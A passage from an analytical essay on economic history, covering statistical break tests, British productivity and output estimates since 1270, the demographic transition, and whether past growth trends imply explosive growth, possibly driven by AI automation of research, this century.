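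The industrial revolution hardly stands out when time is measured in doublings of the economy. Christiano's list of doubling times since the year 1 contains seven changes from one doubling to the next. The largest is the drop from 600 years to 200, for the doubling between about 1600 and 1800. On a logarithmic scale, that drop is only 1.3 standard deviations above the average change. But with just seven rounded figures, a real break would have to be enormous to show up. Measuring time in doublings also assumes part of what the test is meant to establish, that the pace of change depends on the size of the economy.

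The world growth estimates can't show how sudden the change was, because between 1700 and 1913 they include only two dates, 1820 and 1870. A jump within a decade and a steady rise over a century could produce the same averages. Britain, where the industrial revolution began, has annual estimates for the whole period.

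## How abruptly growth rose in Britain

Britain industrialised first, with no industrial country to copy, so its records are the best place to look for a sudden change in growth. Economic historians have estimated English wages and population for every decade since 1250 and output for every year since 1270. These series are unusually long, which makes it possible to test formally whether growth broke from its earlier trend.

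### Tests for a break

Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, suits a date chosen in advance, such as 1800. The researcher fits one line to the whole record, then separate lines to the years before and after the date, and compares the errors:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in each line. A large F means the separate lines fit much better than they would by chance. Kremer used this type of test to check for a break at 1800.

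Researchers who choose the date after looking at the data find breaks too easily, because the largest of many F values is often high by chance. To correct for this, Donald Andrews's 1993 test calculates F for every date in the middle part of the record and compares the largest with a higher threshold. When one coefficient is tested for a break, the threshold rises from about 3.8 to almost 9. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. They find the dates that leave the smallest errors with one break, then with two, and so on, and stop when another break no longer improves the fit enough.

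These tests assume that the growth rate is constant between breaks, so they can find a break even when growth accelerated smoothly, because a few flat steps fit a rising curve better than one flat line does.

### Reading productivity from wages

Productivity is how much people produce from a given amount of land, labour and capital. Nobody recorded it in medieval England, but Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, infer it from wages and population. Their simplest equation is

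w = φ + a − α·l

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, a is the logarithm of productivity, l is the logarithm of the number of workers and φ is a constant. Because land is fixed, a 1% larger workforce lowers the wage by α%.

Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death of 1348 to estimate α, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. This gives an α of 0.70, so halving the population raises wages by 62% if productivity stays the same. If wages rose by 80% instead, productivity must have risen by about 11%.

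From 1300 to 1450, plagues halved the English population and wages rose. From 1450 to 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much. Later in the seventeenth century, wages rose above the level that the earlier relationship between population and wages implied for a population of that size.

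The full model adds capital, random plagues and a population that grows faster when incomes are higher. It allows average productivity growth to change twice. Bouscasse and colleagues fixed one change at 1810 and estimated the date of the other, which could fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800. The table gives growth per decade, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
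|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% (−1 to 2) | 4% (2 to 10) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| Capital added | 0% (−1 to 1) | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| Capital added, and land can become less important | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. At 2% a decade, productivity takes about 350 years to double, and at 5% about 140.

The most likely date for the first change is 1600, but the evidence for that decade is not overwhelming. In the simplest version, there is a 59% chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680. In that version, productivity also grows by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810, which looks more like a gradual rise than a single step.

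The method assumes that wages equalled what an extra worker added to output. If employers lost their power to hold wages down, this would appear in the estimates as rising productivity, although the error would be small if the change was slow. People may also have worked more days each year. When Bouscasse and colleagues included estimates of days worked, their estimate of productivity growth after 1600 rose to 3% a decade and their estimate after 1810 rose to 6%, but the date when growth began stayed the same.

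Population responded slowly to income. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and a population cut by plague took more than a century to recover half its losses. A Malthusian economy with modest productivity growth could therefore keep incomes well above their old level for centuries. A long rise in income, like that of the Dutch golden age, does not by itself show that an economy had escaped Malthusian limits.

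### Why land became less of a limit

The last two versions in the table use the same wages and population, but productivity growth after 1810 is 16% a decade in one and 5% in the other. The difference comes from land, which became less important as coal replaced energy from food, animal feed and firewood. Coal supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92% in 1850. Total energy use in 1850 was nearly eleven times its 1700 level.

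Bouscasse and colleagues use land rents to measure how much land mattered to production. After 1760 the number of workers and the amount of capital grew very rapidly. If land had stayed as important as before, rents should have risen sharply, but they rose only modestly. In their model, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before the industrial revolution and by only 0.29% in 1860.

This changes how much a growing population can produce. If labour and capital both double on the same land, output rises by 38% with the older figure and by 64% with the later one, with no change in productivity. Britain's population was growing quickly, so output grew much faster as land became less of a limit. With the older figure, population growth also lowers wages more. Wages rose after 1800, so a model that uses the older figure needs very fast productivity growth to explain the rise.

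Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether to count this as productivity growth is partly a matter of definition. Output rose just as fast either way. But the result matters for whether the rule governing growth changed, because Kremer's equations keep the importance of land fixed, whereas here it fell by nearly half within a century.

### How the second step moved between drafts

The paper went through several versions, and the second step changed much more than the first.

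| Version | After 1600 | Next period | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | 4% a decade until 1810 | 18% a decade from 1810 | 440% higher |
| 2023 draft | 3% a decade until 1760 | 6% a decade, 1770–1860 | 130% higher |
| 2025 article | 2% a decade until 1800 | 5% a decade, 1810–1860 | 95% higher |

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) chose the dates of both steps up in growth by how well the model fitted, and 1800 was the only serious alternative to 1810 for the second. They concluded that the industrial revolution was revolutionary and that the record contradicted theories of slowly increasing growth. Their main model left out capital and held the importance of land fixed. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) included capital, let the importance of land change, and moved the second step to 1760. In an essay on another draft, Steinsson puts growth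 at 3% a decade after 1600 and 4% from 1760 to 1860, and calls the increase minimal.

The wage data barely changed between drafts, so the drafts differ mainly in how they explain wages. Productivity growth is the growth left after a model accounts for land, labour and capital. When researchers account for one more cause, less is left, and a break can shrink or move to another date. Every revision kept the start at around 1600, but the second step shrank from a jump of 4% to 18% to one of 2% to 5%. That makes the argument against smooth acceleration much weaker where it relied on the larger jump.

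### The dispute over output

Economists had already argued over output in a similar way. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of growth during the industrial revolution, to about 0.5% a year for those decades. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they were too small a part of the economy to raise the total as much as Deane and Cole had thought.

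The revision also raised estimates of earlier income. If income in 1830 is known, growth of 1.6% a year over the previous thirty years implies that income in 1800 was 62% of its 1830 level, while growth of 0.5% implies 86%. Slower growth during the industrial revolution therefore means more growth happened before it. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) built the first annual series of British output for 1700 to 1870, and their results broadly agreed with Crafts and Harley.

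In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Broadberry, Campbell, Klein and colleagues extended the record back to the thirteenth century by adding up output from farming, industry and services. They found that income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. In 1700 prices, it was about £6 in the early fourteenth century, £8 in the 1550s and nearly £13 in 1700. By contrast, the economic historian Gregory Clark had used wages, rents and returns on capital and found that incomes were no higher at the industrial revolution than four hundred years earlier. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the disagreement over productivity to an error in Clark's 2010 series that created a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s.

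### Six centuries of annual data

Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight trends to the series from Broadberry and colleagues, extended to 1913.

| Measure | Trend growth per year |
|---|---|
| Output per person | 0.03% until 1663; 0.84% until 1707; 0.27% until 1822; 1.03% afterwards |
| Industrial output per person | 0.15% until 1663; 0.63% until 1822; 1.62% afterwards |
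| Total output | Zero until 1348; −0.15% from 1352 to 1476; 0.60% until 1781; 2.04% afterwards |
| Total industrial output | −0.34% until 1446; 0.67% until 1781; 2.66% afterwards |

The Black Death raised the level of output per person by 36%, but the trend afterwards was as flat as before.

Output per person took off in the 1660s, but total output shows no break in the seventeenth century. The English population shrank slightly between 1650 and 1700, so the same growth in total output was shared among fewer people. Total output had been growing by 0.6% a year since the late fifteenth century, at first largely because the population was recovering from the plague. The population didn't regain its level of the 1340s until the early seventeenth century. British growth therefore began in about 1476 if measured by total output, 1600 if measured by productivity and 1663 if measured by output per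 person.

Crafts and Mills chose their dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and colleagues' historical account. They avoided automatic methods because these were not designed for trends of this kind and usually assume that errors in neighbouring years are unrelated, which was clearly untrue here. But the narrow ranges around their growth rates leave out any uncertainty about the dates. Another group of economists fixed the number of breaks at two and, using data that ran to 2011, estimated that they fell in 1582 and 1853.

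Crafts and Mills also tried methods that allow growth to change gradually. When they fit a smooth curve to total output, trend growth peaks at 2.4% a year in 1851, but the estimates are so uncertain that no difference between periods is statistically significant. For the years after 1781, they prefer a curved trend to a straight one. With the curved trend, growth jumps from about 0.6% to about 1.4% a year in 1781, climbs gradually to 2.3% by 1857 and then declines. The jump in 1781 accounts for a little under half of the total rise.

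### Breaks or shocks that last

Crafts and Mills also tested whether shocks to the economy fade. If a war leaves output 5% below its trend and the shock fades, output returns to that trend within some years. Output stays 5% below the trend if the shock lasts. In Roodman's model, shocks last and even grow.

Crafts and Mills found that shocks to output per person faded in each of their periods. This counts against luck as the explanation for the industrial revolution, because the gains from ordinary good years would not have accumulated. However, the result depends on including the breaks in 1707 and 1822. When they treated all the years after 1663 as one period, the test gave no sign that shocks faded.

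The British data can thus be described either as a few breaks with short-lived shocks between them, or as one process in which shocks last and no breaks are needed. Choosing the break dates after seeing the data favours the first description, because trends fitted to follow the series leave only small, brief departures. A fair test would have to allow for this freedom to choose dates, as Andrews's test does.

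### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, except at rare breaks when that amount changes, rather than by the roughly constant percentage most economists expect. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% in the year after it reaches 200. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the level of productivity, so the scale exponent is −1 and the growth rate falls between breaks.

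For the years before 1890, Philippon estimates productivity from British income per person. He sets the 1930 level at 1. On that scale, productivity stays at about 0.3 until 1650, then rises by about 0.001 a year until 1830 and by 0.0046 a year until 1930. At that point he switches to American data, and the annual gain rises to 0.042. The percentage growth rate starts at about 0.35% a year in 1650 and falls gradually to 0.2% by 1830, then jumps to more than 0.9% and gradually falls again.

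This pattern of jumps and fading growth resembles the S-curves that Howes described. But the British breaks are weaker evidence than the American one. Philippon ran Bai and Perron's test on the American series and found a single, very clear break in 1933. He identified the British breaks less formally, and in the first version of his paper he placed them in the late 1600s and early 1800s. His estimates also leave out changes in working hours, so the rise after 1650 may partly reflect people working more.

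Another method dates the transition without historical output data. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, use a model like Hansen and Prescott's, in which the share of workers on farms shrinks at a constant rate once the transition starts. They measured that rate in data from after the Second World War and extrapolated back to the year when the share would have been 100%. This gives 1812 for Britain, and output per person did grow slowly before then and increasingly fast afterwards. But 1812 can't be when workers began to leave farming, because other estimates, cited by Bouscasse and colleagues, have the farm share falling from about 1600.

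### Fewer years of shrinking

Long-run growth is an average of good years and bad years. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, separate the two:

g = f₊·g₊ + f₋·g₋

Here g is average growth, f₊ and f₋ are the shares of years in which income per person grew and shrank, and g₊ and g₋ are the average changes in those years.

| Britain | 1700–1750 | 1800–1870 |
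|---|---|---|
| Share of years with growth | 50% | 61% |
| Average change in those years | +4.76% | +3.00% |
| Share of years with shrinking | 50% | 39% |
| Average change in those years | −4.31% | −2.73% |
| Average growth over all years | 0.23% | 0.79% |

Years of growth became more common, but the economy grew more slowly in them, and together they added less to overall growth than before. Overall growth rose only because the economy shrank less often and by less. Broadberry and Wallis find the same pattern in other countries. Britain and the Netherlands overtook Italy and Spain between 1348 and 1870 because they had far fewer long spells of decline, although they had no more long spells of growth. The published article, Broadberry and Wallis (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

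The finding fits the idea that early economies could grow quickly but kept losing their gains. It doesn't show that the underlying trend stayed the same. If yearly swings had shrunk around an unchanged trend, the contribution of good years and the damage from bad years would have fallen equally, and average growth would not have risen. In Britain the contribution of good years fell by about 0.5 percentage points and the damage from bad years fell by 1.1, so average growth rose by the difference. A higher trend with smaller swings would produce this pattern. Some of the larger swings before 1750 may also be errors in the data.

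### What two steps mean for each reading

A rise in growth around 1600 and another around 1800 are hard to reconcile with the view that the industrial revolution was one sudden event. It is less clear whether they suggest that growth over the longer record had distinct breaks or varied randomly around a long-run trend.

The estimate of zero growth in England before 1600 doesn't rule out a long acceleration, because the data can't distinguish zero growth from very slow growth. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of only about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within the range that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England.

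Total output fits the accelerating trend surprisingly well. It grew 3.4 times as fast after 1781 as in the three centuries before, and was on average nearly ten times as large. Applied to these figures, the rough formula used earlier for world output gives a B of 0.54, almost the same as Roodman's 0.55. The match is partly luck, since a single jump would also give a positive B, and Kremer's theory is about everyone who shares ideas, not one country. With that B, growth should also have risen about 2.7-fold between 1476 and 1781, but Crafts and Mills fit those years with a straight line. Recovery from the plague may have hidden some acceleration by raising growth early in that period.

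Researchers disagree about whether a two-step rise in growth supports theories in which growth builds up by itself. In their 2021 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues counted two sharp steps as evidence against Galor and Weil's model. Crafts and Mills thought a later version of Galor's theory predicts a two-stage acceleration. British data can't test such a theory unless it specifies how fast each stage should be.

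British output grew by about 2% a year after 1781, doubling every 34 years. In Hanson's industrial growth mode, output doubles every 15 years in one version and every 6.3 in the other. Hanson's defenders say that each country switched quickly to this mode, but Britain, the first country to industrialise, had still not reached either rate after more than a century. Adding modes for 1600, 1800 and 1930 would fit better, but so many small increases in the growth rate would be hard to distinguish from a gradual acceleration.

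Both steps could be part of a single transition if it lasted about 250 years. Allen's account implies an early, slower stage, because the trade boom came before the machines. The Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown, came too late to start growth that began around 1600, but may have helped to sustain it.

### How a local jump becomes a gradual world trend

Suppose that growth in each of five groups of countries jumps overnight from 0.2% to 2% a year. The groups start with 3%, 12%, 25%, 30% and 30% of world output, and their growth jumps in 1780, 1830, 1870, 1910 and 1950, respectively.

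| Period | World growth per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1780 | 0.20% |
| 1780–1830 | 0.29% |
| 1830–1870 | 0.65% |
| 1870–1910 | 1.29% |
| 1910–1950 | 1.79% |
| After 1950 | 2.00% |

World output in the example accelerates steadily for nearly two centuries, although no country accelerates gradually. Smooth growth in world output is therefore poor evidence against abrupt changes in individual countries. National figures average across industries in the same way. British industrial output sped up more than total output did in 1781, and individual industries such as cotton sped up even more.

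However, the spread of growth from country to country can't fully explain the history of world growth. In the example, world growth never exceeds the leading country's 2% a year, but actual world output grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973. For that to happen, follower countries had to catch up by growing faster than the leader had, and the leading economies had to speed up again.

Britain cannot account for the first part of the rise either. World growth increased from 0.19% a year in 1500–1700 to 0.52% in 1700–1820. If Britain produced 5% of the world's output, the step in its growth from 0.6% to 2% in 1781 added only 0.07 percentage points to world growth, and only for the last four decades of that period. Most of the early acceleration must have come from other countries, where population was growing faster and which had not yet industrialized.

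## Whether steady growth since the mid-twentieth century ended the trend

World output grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, faster than in any other period in Roodman's series. It has grown more slowly since, even though the economy has kept getting larger. If larger economies grow faster, the slowdown needs an explanation.

Population growth peaked at about the same time. It reached 2.3% a year in 1963 and fell below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The United Nations projects 8.30 billion people in July 2026, growth of 0.83% that year and a shrinking population by 2084, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after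 3.5% in 2025. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of about 1.7% a year since 1820.

### How far growth has fallen behind

Under the hyperbolic rule, output would become infinite in 1/(B × the current growth rate) years. That date stays the same as long as the economy follows the rule exactly, but it moves a year later every year if the growth rate stays constant. The table uses a B of 0.55 and counts from the middle of each period. Growth rates come from Roodman's series, except for the IMF figures in the last row.

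| Period | Growth per year | Year in which output would become infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 2110 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 2060 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1980 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 2035 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2000 |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 2045 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 2060 |
| 2025–2027 | 3.3% | 2080 |

Since the 1960s, the date has moved about 80 years later in only 65 years, because growth has stopped accelerating and has also slowed.

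The long-run trend has continued after earlier pauses. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy (2021) compared the recent pause with two earlier ones and looked at frontier economies, the countries with the most advanced technology of their time. The last column below shows how much the growth rate should have risen in each case if B is 0.55.

| Pause | Growth in output | Expected rise in the growth rate |
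|---|---|---|
| World, 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| World, 1200–1400 | None | None |
| World, 1970–2020 | 5.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Frontier economies, 1900–2020 | 10- to 15-fold | 3.5- to 4.4-fold |

The world economy grew so little during the earlier pauses that the trend implied little or no acceleration, and a run of bad luck could easily have hidden it. The recent pause is much harder to dismiss as bad luck, especially at the frontier.

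Davidson finds that frontier growth accelerates in records that start in 1700 or 1800, but looks roughly constant in records that start around 1900. American growth therefore accelerated somewhat in the nineteenth century, which the 1.7% average doesn't show. Since then, frontier countries have raised the share of income they spend on research, women have entered paid work in large numbers and people have spent longer in education. These changes should have made growth faster, which makes the lack of acceleration more surprising.

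Roodman's equation describes the whole world and doesn't strictly require any one country to accelerate. Frontier economies might advance in spurts, while poorer countries catch up in between and keep world growth on trend. Davidson replies that it would be a surprising coincidence if such uneven progress added up to a smooth curve.

### How smaller families could have stopped the acceleration

The leading explanation is the demographic transition. Davidson argues that falling birth rates in developed countries from about 1880 broke the loop in Kremer's theory, in which extra output led to more people, who produced more ideas. After that, extra output made people richer and better educated but didn't lead to population growth.

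Machines could make up for a shortage of workers but not a shortage of inventors. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, so farms could produce more without more people, but it still took people to invent better ways to farm.

Extra output still pays for machines, schools and laboratories. Whether this is enough to keep growth accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. In Roodman's example economy, capital, people and skills each have an exponent of 0.3. Let m be the sum of the exponents of those that grow when output does. Growth tends to accelerate if each 1% improvement in technology makes further research less productive by no more than

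m/(1 − m) per cent

If capital, people and skills all respond to output, m is 0.9 and the limit is 9%. If population stops responding, m falls to 0.6 and the limit drops to 1.5%. Roodman estimates the actual fall at about 3%, and Davidson cites an estimate of 2.1% by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Both estimates lie between the two limits, so growth in this economy accelerates while extra output leads to more people, but can't keep accelerating once population stops responding.

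Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from several other growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, even though research was getting harder. He accepts that growth may instead have stopped accelerating because research became so much harder in the twentieth century.

Acceleration through population growth also had a biological limit. In Jones's model, each child takes up a fixed amount of its parents' time, which limits how many they can have. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. It leaves open whether growth used to depend on the size of the economy or of the population. If it depended on population, the trend was bound to end once growth reached a few per cent a year, even if families had stayed large.

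### Why the break could date from 1880 or 1960

Growth in total world output stopped accelerating around 1960, whereas growth in rich countries' income per person stopped accelerating soon after 1880. The demographic transition can explain both dates because it reached rich countries first. Their birth rates had been falling since about 1880. In poorer countries, death rates fell well before birth rates did, so the world's population growth rate kept rising until 1963. Those countries could also catch up by adopting technology that richer ones already had, which further raised the growth of world output.

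Smaller families then became common in most of the world. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, the average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today. Population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children.

Slower population growth reduces output growth directly, before it has any effect on invention, because fewer people join the workforce. Population growth has fallen by about 1.5 percentage points since its peak in 1963, and output growth is about 1.6 points below its 1950–1973 average, so slower population growth could account for much of the slowdown in total output. The constant growth of income per person at the frontier is better evidence about the loop between people and ideas.

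But the timing there fits the theory poorly. Children born in 1880 would not have invented much until after 1900, so smaller families should have affected research only decades later. Kremer's theory also concerns everyone who can share ideas, and the growth rate of that population kept rising until 1963. The theory can explain why frontier growth had stopped accelerating by about 1900 only if most useful ideas came from the rich countries, where birth rates fell first.

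### What could keep growth steady

The broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it then stayed so close to constant. As Roodman argues, theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Davidson illustrates the problem with a 1962 model by the economist Marvin Frankel, in which workers become more productive as each has more capital. Growth is constant only if doubling the capital per worker makes each worker exactly twice as productive. If productivity instead rises by a factor of 2.1, output heads towards infinity, and if it rises by a factor of 1.9, growth fades away. Solow considered it unrealistic to expect the factor to be exactly two.

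Steady growth at the frontier since 1900 is strong evidence against a B of 0.55 over that period, but it doesn't show that B is exactly zero rather than slightly positive or negative. If B were 0.05 at the frontier, a twelvefold rise in output would have increased the growth rate only from 2% to about 2.3%, too little to notice among booms and slumps.

Some force might hold growth steady without such luck. In a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, a growing economy attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly and stop growth from accelerating. Davidson thinks the model has implausible consequences. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would eventually make output infinite. He still takes the model as a sign that some market forces could keep growth steady.

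He finds Jones's explanation more convincing. Research keeps getting harder, but the number of researchers has been growing fast enough to make up for it. If λ is 1 in Jones's equation for new ideas, steady progress requires

growth of technology = growth of research effort / (1 − φ)

Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1, so research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. If effort stopped growing, progress would slow from 1% a year to 0.5% after 32 years and 0.24% after a century.

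Population growth has supplied some of the extra researchers. Others came from a rising share of people working in research and from countries such as Japan joining the frontier. These other sources could explain why American incomes kept growing steadily while the country's population growth fell by three-quarters. But the share of people in research can't rise forever. If it started at 1% of a constant population and research effort grew by 3.1% a year, everyone would be a researcher after about 150 years.

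Jones's explanation also requires some coincidence, because the rising share of researchers had to offset slower population growth fairly closely for over a century. But it requires less coincidence than Frankel's model, since the balance only has to hold for a limited time.

### A new pace, a pause or a slowdown

If a force like Peretto's holds growth steady, the economy may have settled into a lasting growth mode. Davidson gives about a 20% chance that some mechanism will keep frontier growth exponential until 2100. A steady mode would fit Hanson's general idea but not his estimates, because at 3.3% a year world output doubles about every 21 years, compared with every 15 or 6.3 years in the industrial mode in his two versions.

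The accelerating trend could instead be intact, with a long run of bad luck holding growth below it. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure lasting a century or so. World output since 1990 is low in the range his model predicts, but not extremely low, and it is less surprising still if luck tends to last, as Christiano thinks. This is a reasonable defence of the trend in world output, but a much weaker one for frontier economies, where the trend implied that growth would roughly quadruple after 1900 and it didn't.

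Jones's explanation implies that growth will slow as the number of researchers grows more slowly. Davidson puts about 75% weight on such models as an explanation of recent growth, and notes that American income per person has grown more slowly since about 2000. Twenty-five years is too short to establish a lasting decline, but the projected fall in population makes it more likely, unless AI can take the place of additional researchers.

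The clearest test would come if the research workforce stopped growing. Income growth at the frontier should fade over the following decades if Jones is right, but continue at about the same rate if a balancing force keeps it steady. A return to the old trend would require growth well above any rate the frontier has sustained.

### What a recent break means for the single trend

If the demographic transition changed how growth responds to size, no single equation linking the two can cover the whole period from 10,000 BCE to the present, even if the agricultural and industrial revolutions were only noise. The accelerating trend could still describe most of history, but its defenders would have to say it ended around 1900 at the frontier and around 1960 for the world.

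They could also keep a single theory by adding family decisions to it, as Kremer, Jones, and Galor and Weil do. But these models no longer imply that a larger economy always grows faster, the simpler claim that Roodman tests with his equation.

Accepting a recent break also weakens the argument that we should presume a single trend because it is simpler. If the rule changed once in the past 150 years, a change around 1800 is easier to believe too.

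The slowdown might also have made the industrial revolution look more unusual than it was, because slow recent growth lowers the acceleration that Roodman estimates from the whole record. When his series ends in 2000 instead of 2019, B rises from 0.55 to 0.60. But each of his rolling forecasts used only figures from before the date it predicted, so the recent slowdown can't explain why output exceeded the forecasts by so much in 1820, 1870 and 1913.

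## What each view implies about a future transformation

Roodman thinks it reasonable, judging by present conditions alone, to expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. Population growth is slowing, and more countries are approaching the technological frontier, so they have less to copy. Forecasts based on the long-run record are far more dramatic, and each assumes that a particular part of the past will repeat.

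### Extending the accelerating trend

In half of the futures Roodman simulates from his preferred fit, output becomes infinite by 2047. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used the same model to estimate when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year, which he calls explosive growth. His median estimate was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. The two dates are close because, with a B of 0.55, the formula for hyperbolic growth gives infinite output only about six years after growth reaches 30% a year.

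Roodman's fit gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite, but that figure makes sense only if the equation is certain to hold. When he fitted the equation to population instead of output, the median date for reaching infinity moved to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. He attributes the delay to the unexpected fall in birth rates.

The 2047 date also depends on an overestimate of current growth. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, Roodman's equation implies growth of about 7% a year, about twice the actual rate. Davidson therefore built a version that keeps the acceleration but starts from the recent rate of about 3.5%, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years. He gives this version more weight than Roodman's. It is the better forecast, because a model that overestimates current growth by so much is less likely to predict the next two decades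 well.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. His equation doesn't allow for people changing how much they invest as the economy changes, or for the limited energy that the Earth receives from the sun and its own interior. In one simulation, he let a growing economy use up its natural resources. Output took off as before, but resources then collapsed and output fell to zero. He suggests that the infinities in his model may be a sign of instability, and that the world economy could speed up or collapse more easily than we would expect from two centuries of fairly steady growth.

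### Extending the growth modes

Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will speed up growth by about the same factor as earlier modes did. In his CES fit, growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 140-fold with industry. He also compares the hunting economy with the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, or about 150 times more slowly. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next mode. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

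The estimate Hanson calls "remarkably precise" rests on three numbers, one of which doesn't measure output. It also depends heavily on the choice of formula. With his plain sum of exponentials, the same method gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The starting point matters too. If we replace the 6.3 years with the world economy's recent doubling time of about 21 years, the ratios for farming and industry give a new doubling time of four to eight weeks.

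Hanson estimates when the next mode might arrive by assuming that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next takes over. The CES version gives dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote the paper. Using brain growth as the comparison gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. The plain sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. He concludes that a transition within the next century is likely if growth doesn't run into fundamental limits first, but the dates are too scattered to support a more exact forecast.

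In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman points out that Hanson's reasoning can extend beyond one new growth mode. If the economy doubled every two weeks in the next mode, and the mode lasted for eight doublings, roughly as many as hunting and farming did, it would be over in four months. In the mode after that, the economy would double in a few hours. A series of modes that keep getting shorter and faster approaches infinity much as a hyperbola does.

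### Forecasting without a trend

If modern growth was a single transition, there is no long-run trend to extend into the future. Removing one barrier, such as scarce energy, doesn't show whether another remains or what would happen if that one were removed too. Garfinkel concluded from his study that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than people had supposed.

Garfinkel still doesn't consider a future transformation unlikely. He estimated that if growth has jumped twice in human history, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. The estimate is for a jump at any time in the future, and it counts the spread of farming as one of the two past jumps, though he isn't sure it was one.

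Waiting times can supply a deadline. Suppose that every doubling of output carries the same chance of ending the current growth mode, but that nobody knows how large that chance is. If k modes have ended over D doublings, and we start with no opinion about whether the chance is large or small, the probability that the current mode ends within the next x doublings is

1 − (D/(D + x))^k

In Hanson's CES fit, hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings, farming for 7.6 and industry for at least 9.2 so far. That is 25.7 doublings in total, during which two modes ended. If world output grows 3.3% a year, it will double about three and a half times by 2100. The formula gives a 22% chance of a new mode by then, and a 50% chance only after more than two centuries. If only the industrial revolution counts as a jump, the chance by 2100 falls to 12%.

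These results depend on measuring time in doublings. If the chance were the same every year instead, two endings in two million years would imply a chance below 0.01% of another by 2100. Christiano's preference for doublings therefore greatly affects the forecast, as well as how he reads the past.

He himself thinks we should expect a significant chance of acceleration during each doubling of output, though decades of slower growth have also made stagnation more likely. His answer to whether the past implies rapid acceleration soon is "maybe, maybe not". He considers even this an important correction to the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He looks to current technology for the rest of the answer.

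The accelerating trend and the growth modes differ less about the future than about the past. Cold Takes notes that both imply a dramatic acceleration this century and an approach to fundamental limits not long after, although some of Hanson's dates would push this into the next century. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecasts extend the same rise in output between the same few eras. The evidence does undermine the argument that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened. Davidson points out that the same reasoning would have ruled out the 0.3% growth of 1400 and the 3% growth of 1900.

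### How AI could close the loop again

If falling birth rates stopped the acceleration, AI could restart it without any change in family size. If machines can do the work of researchers and other workers, a richer society can get more ideas by building more machines, as richer farming societies did by feeding more people. Davidson illustrates this with a robot that does every human job more cheaply than a person. The supply of labour would then grow with output, as it did before about 1880.

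In Roodman's example economy, automating only part of people's work might be enough to make growth accelerate. Once population stops responding to output, the exponents of the inputs that still respond add up to only 0.6, too little to keep growth accelerating. If machines took over a share q of people's work, which has an exponent of 0.3, the sum would rise to 0.6 + 0.3q. Growth would start to accelerate once q passed about 26% if research gets harder as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, or 50% on Roodman's own estimate.

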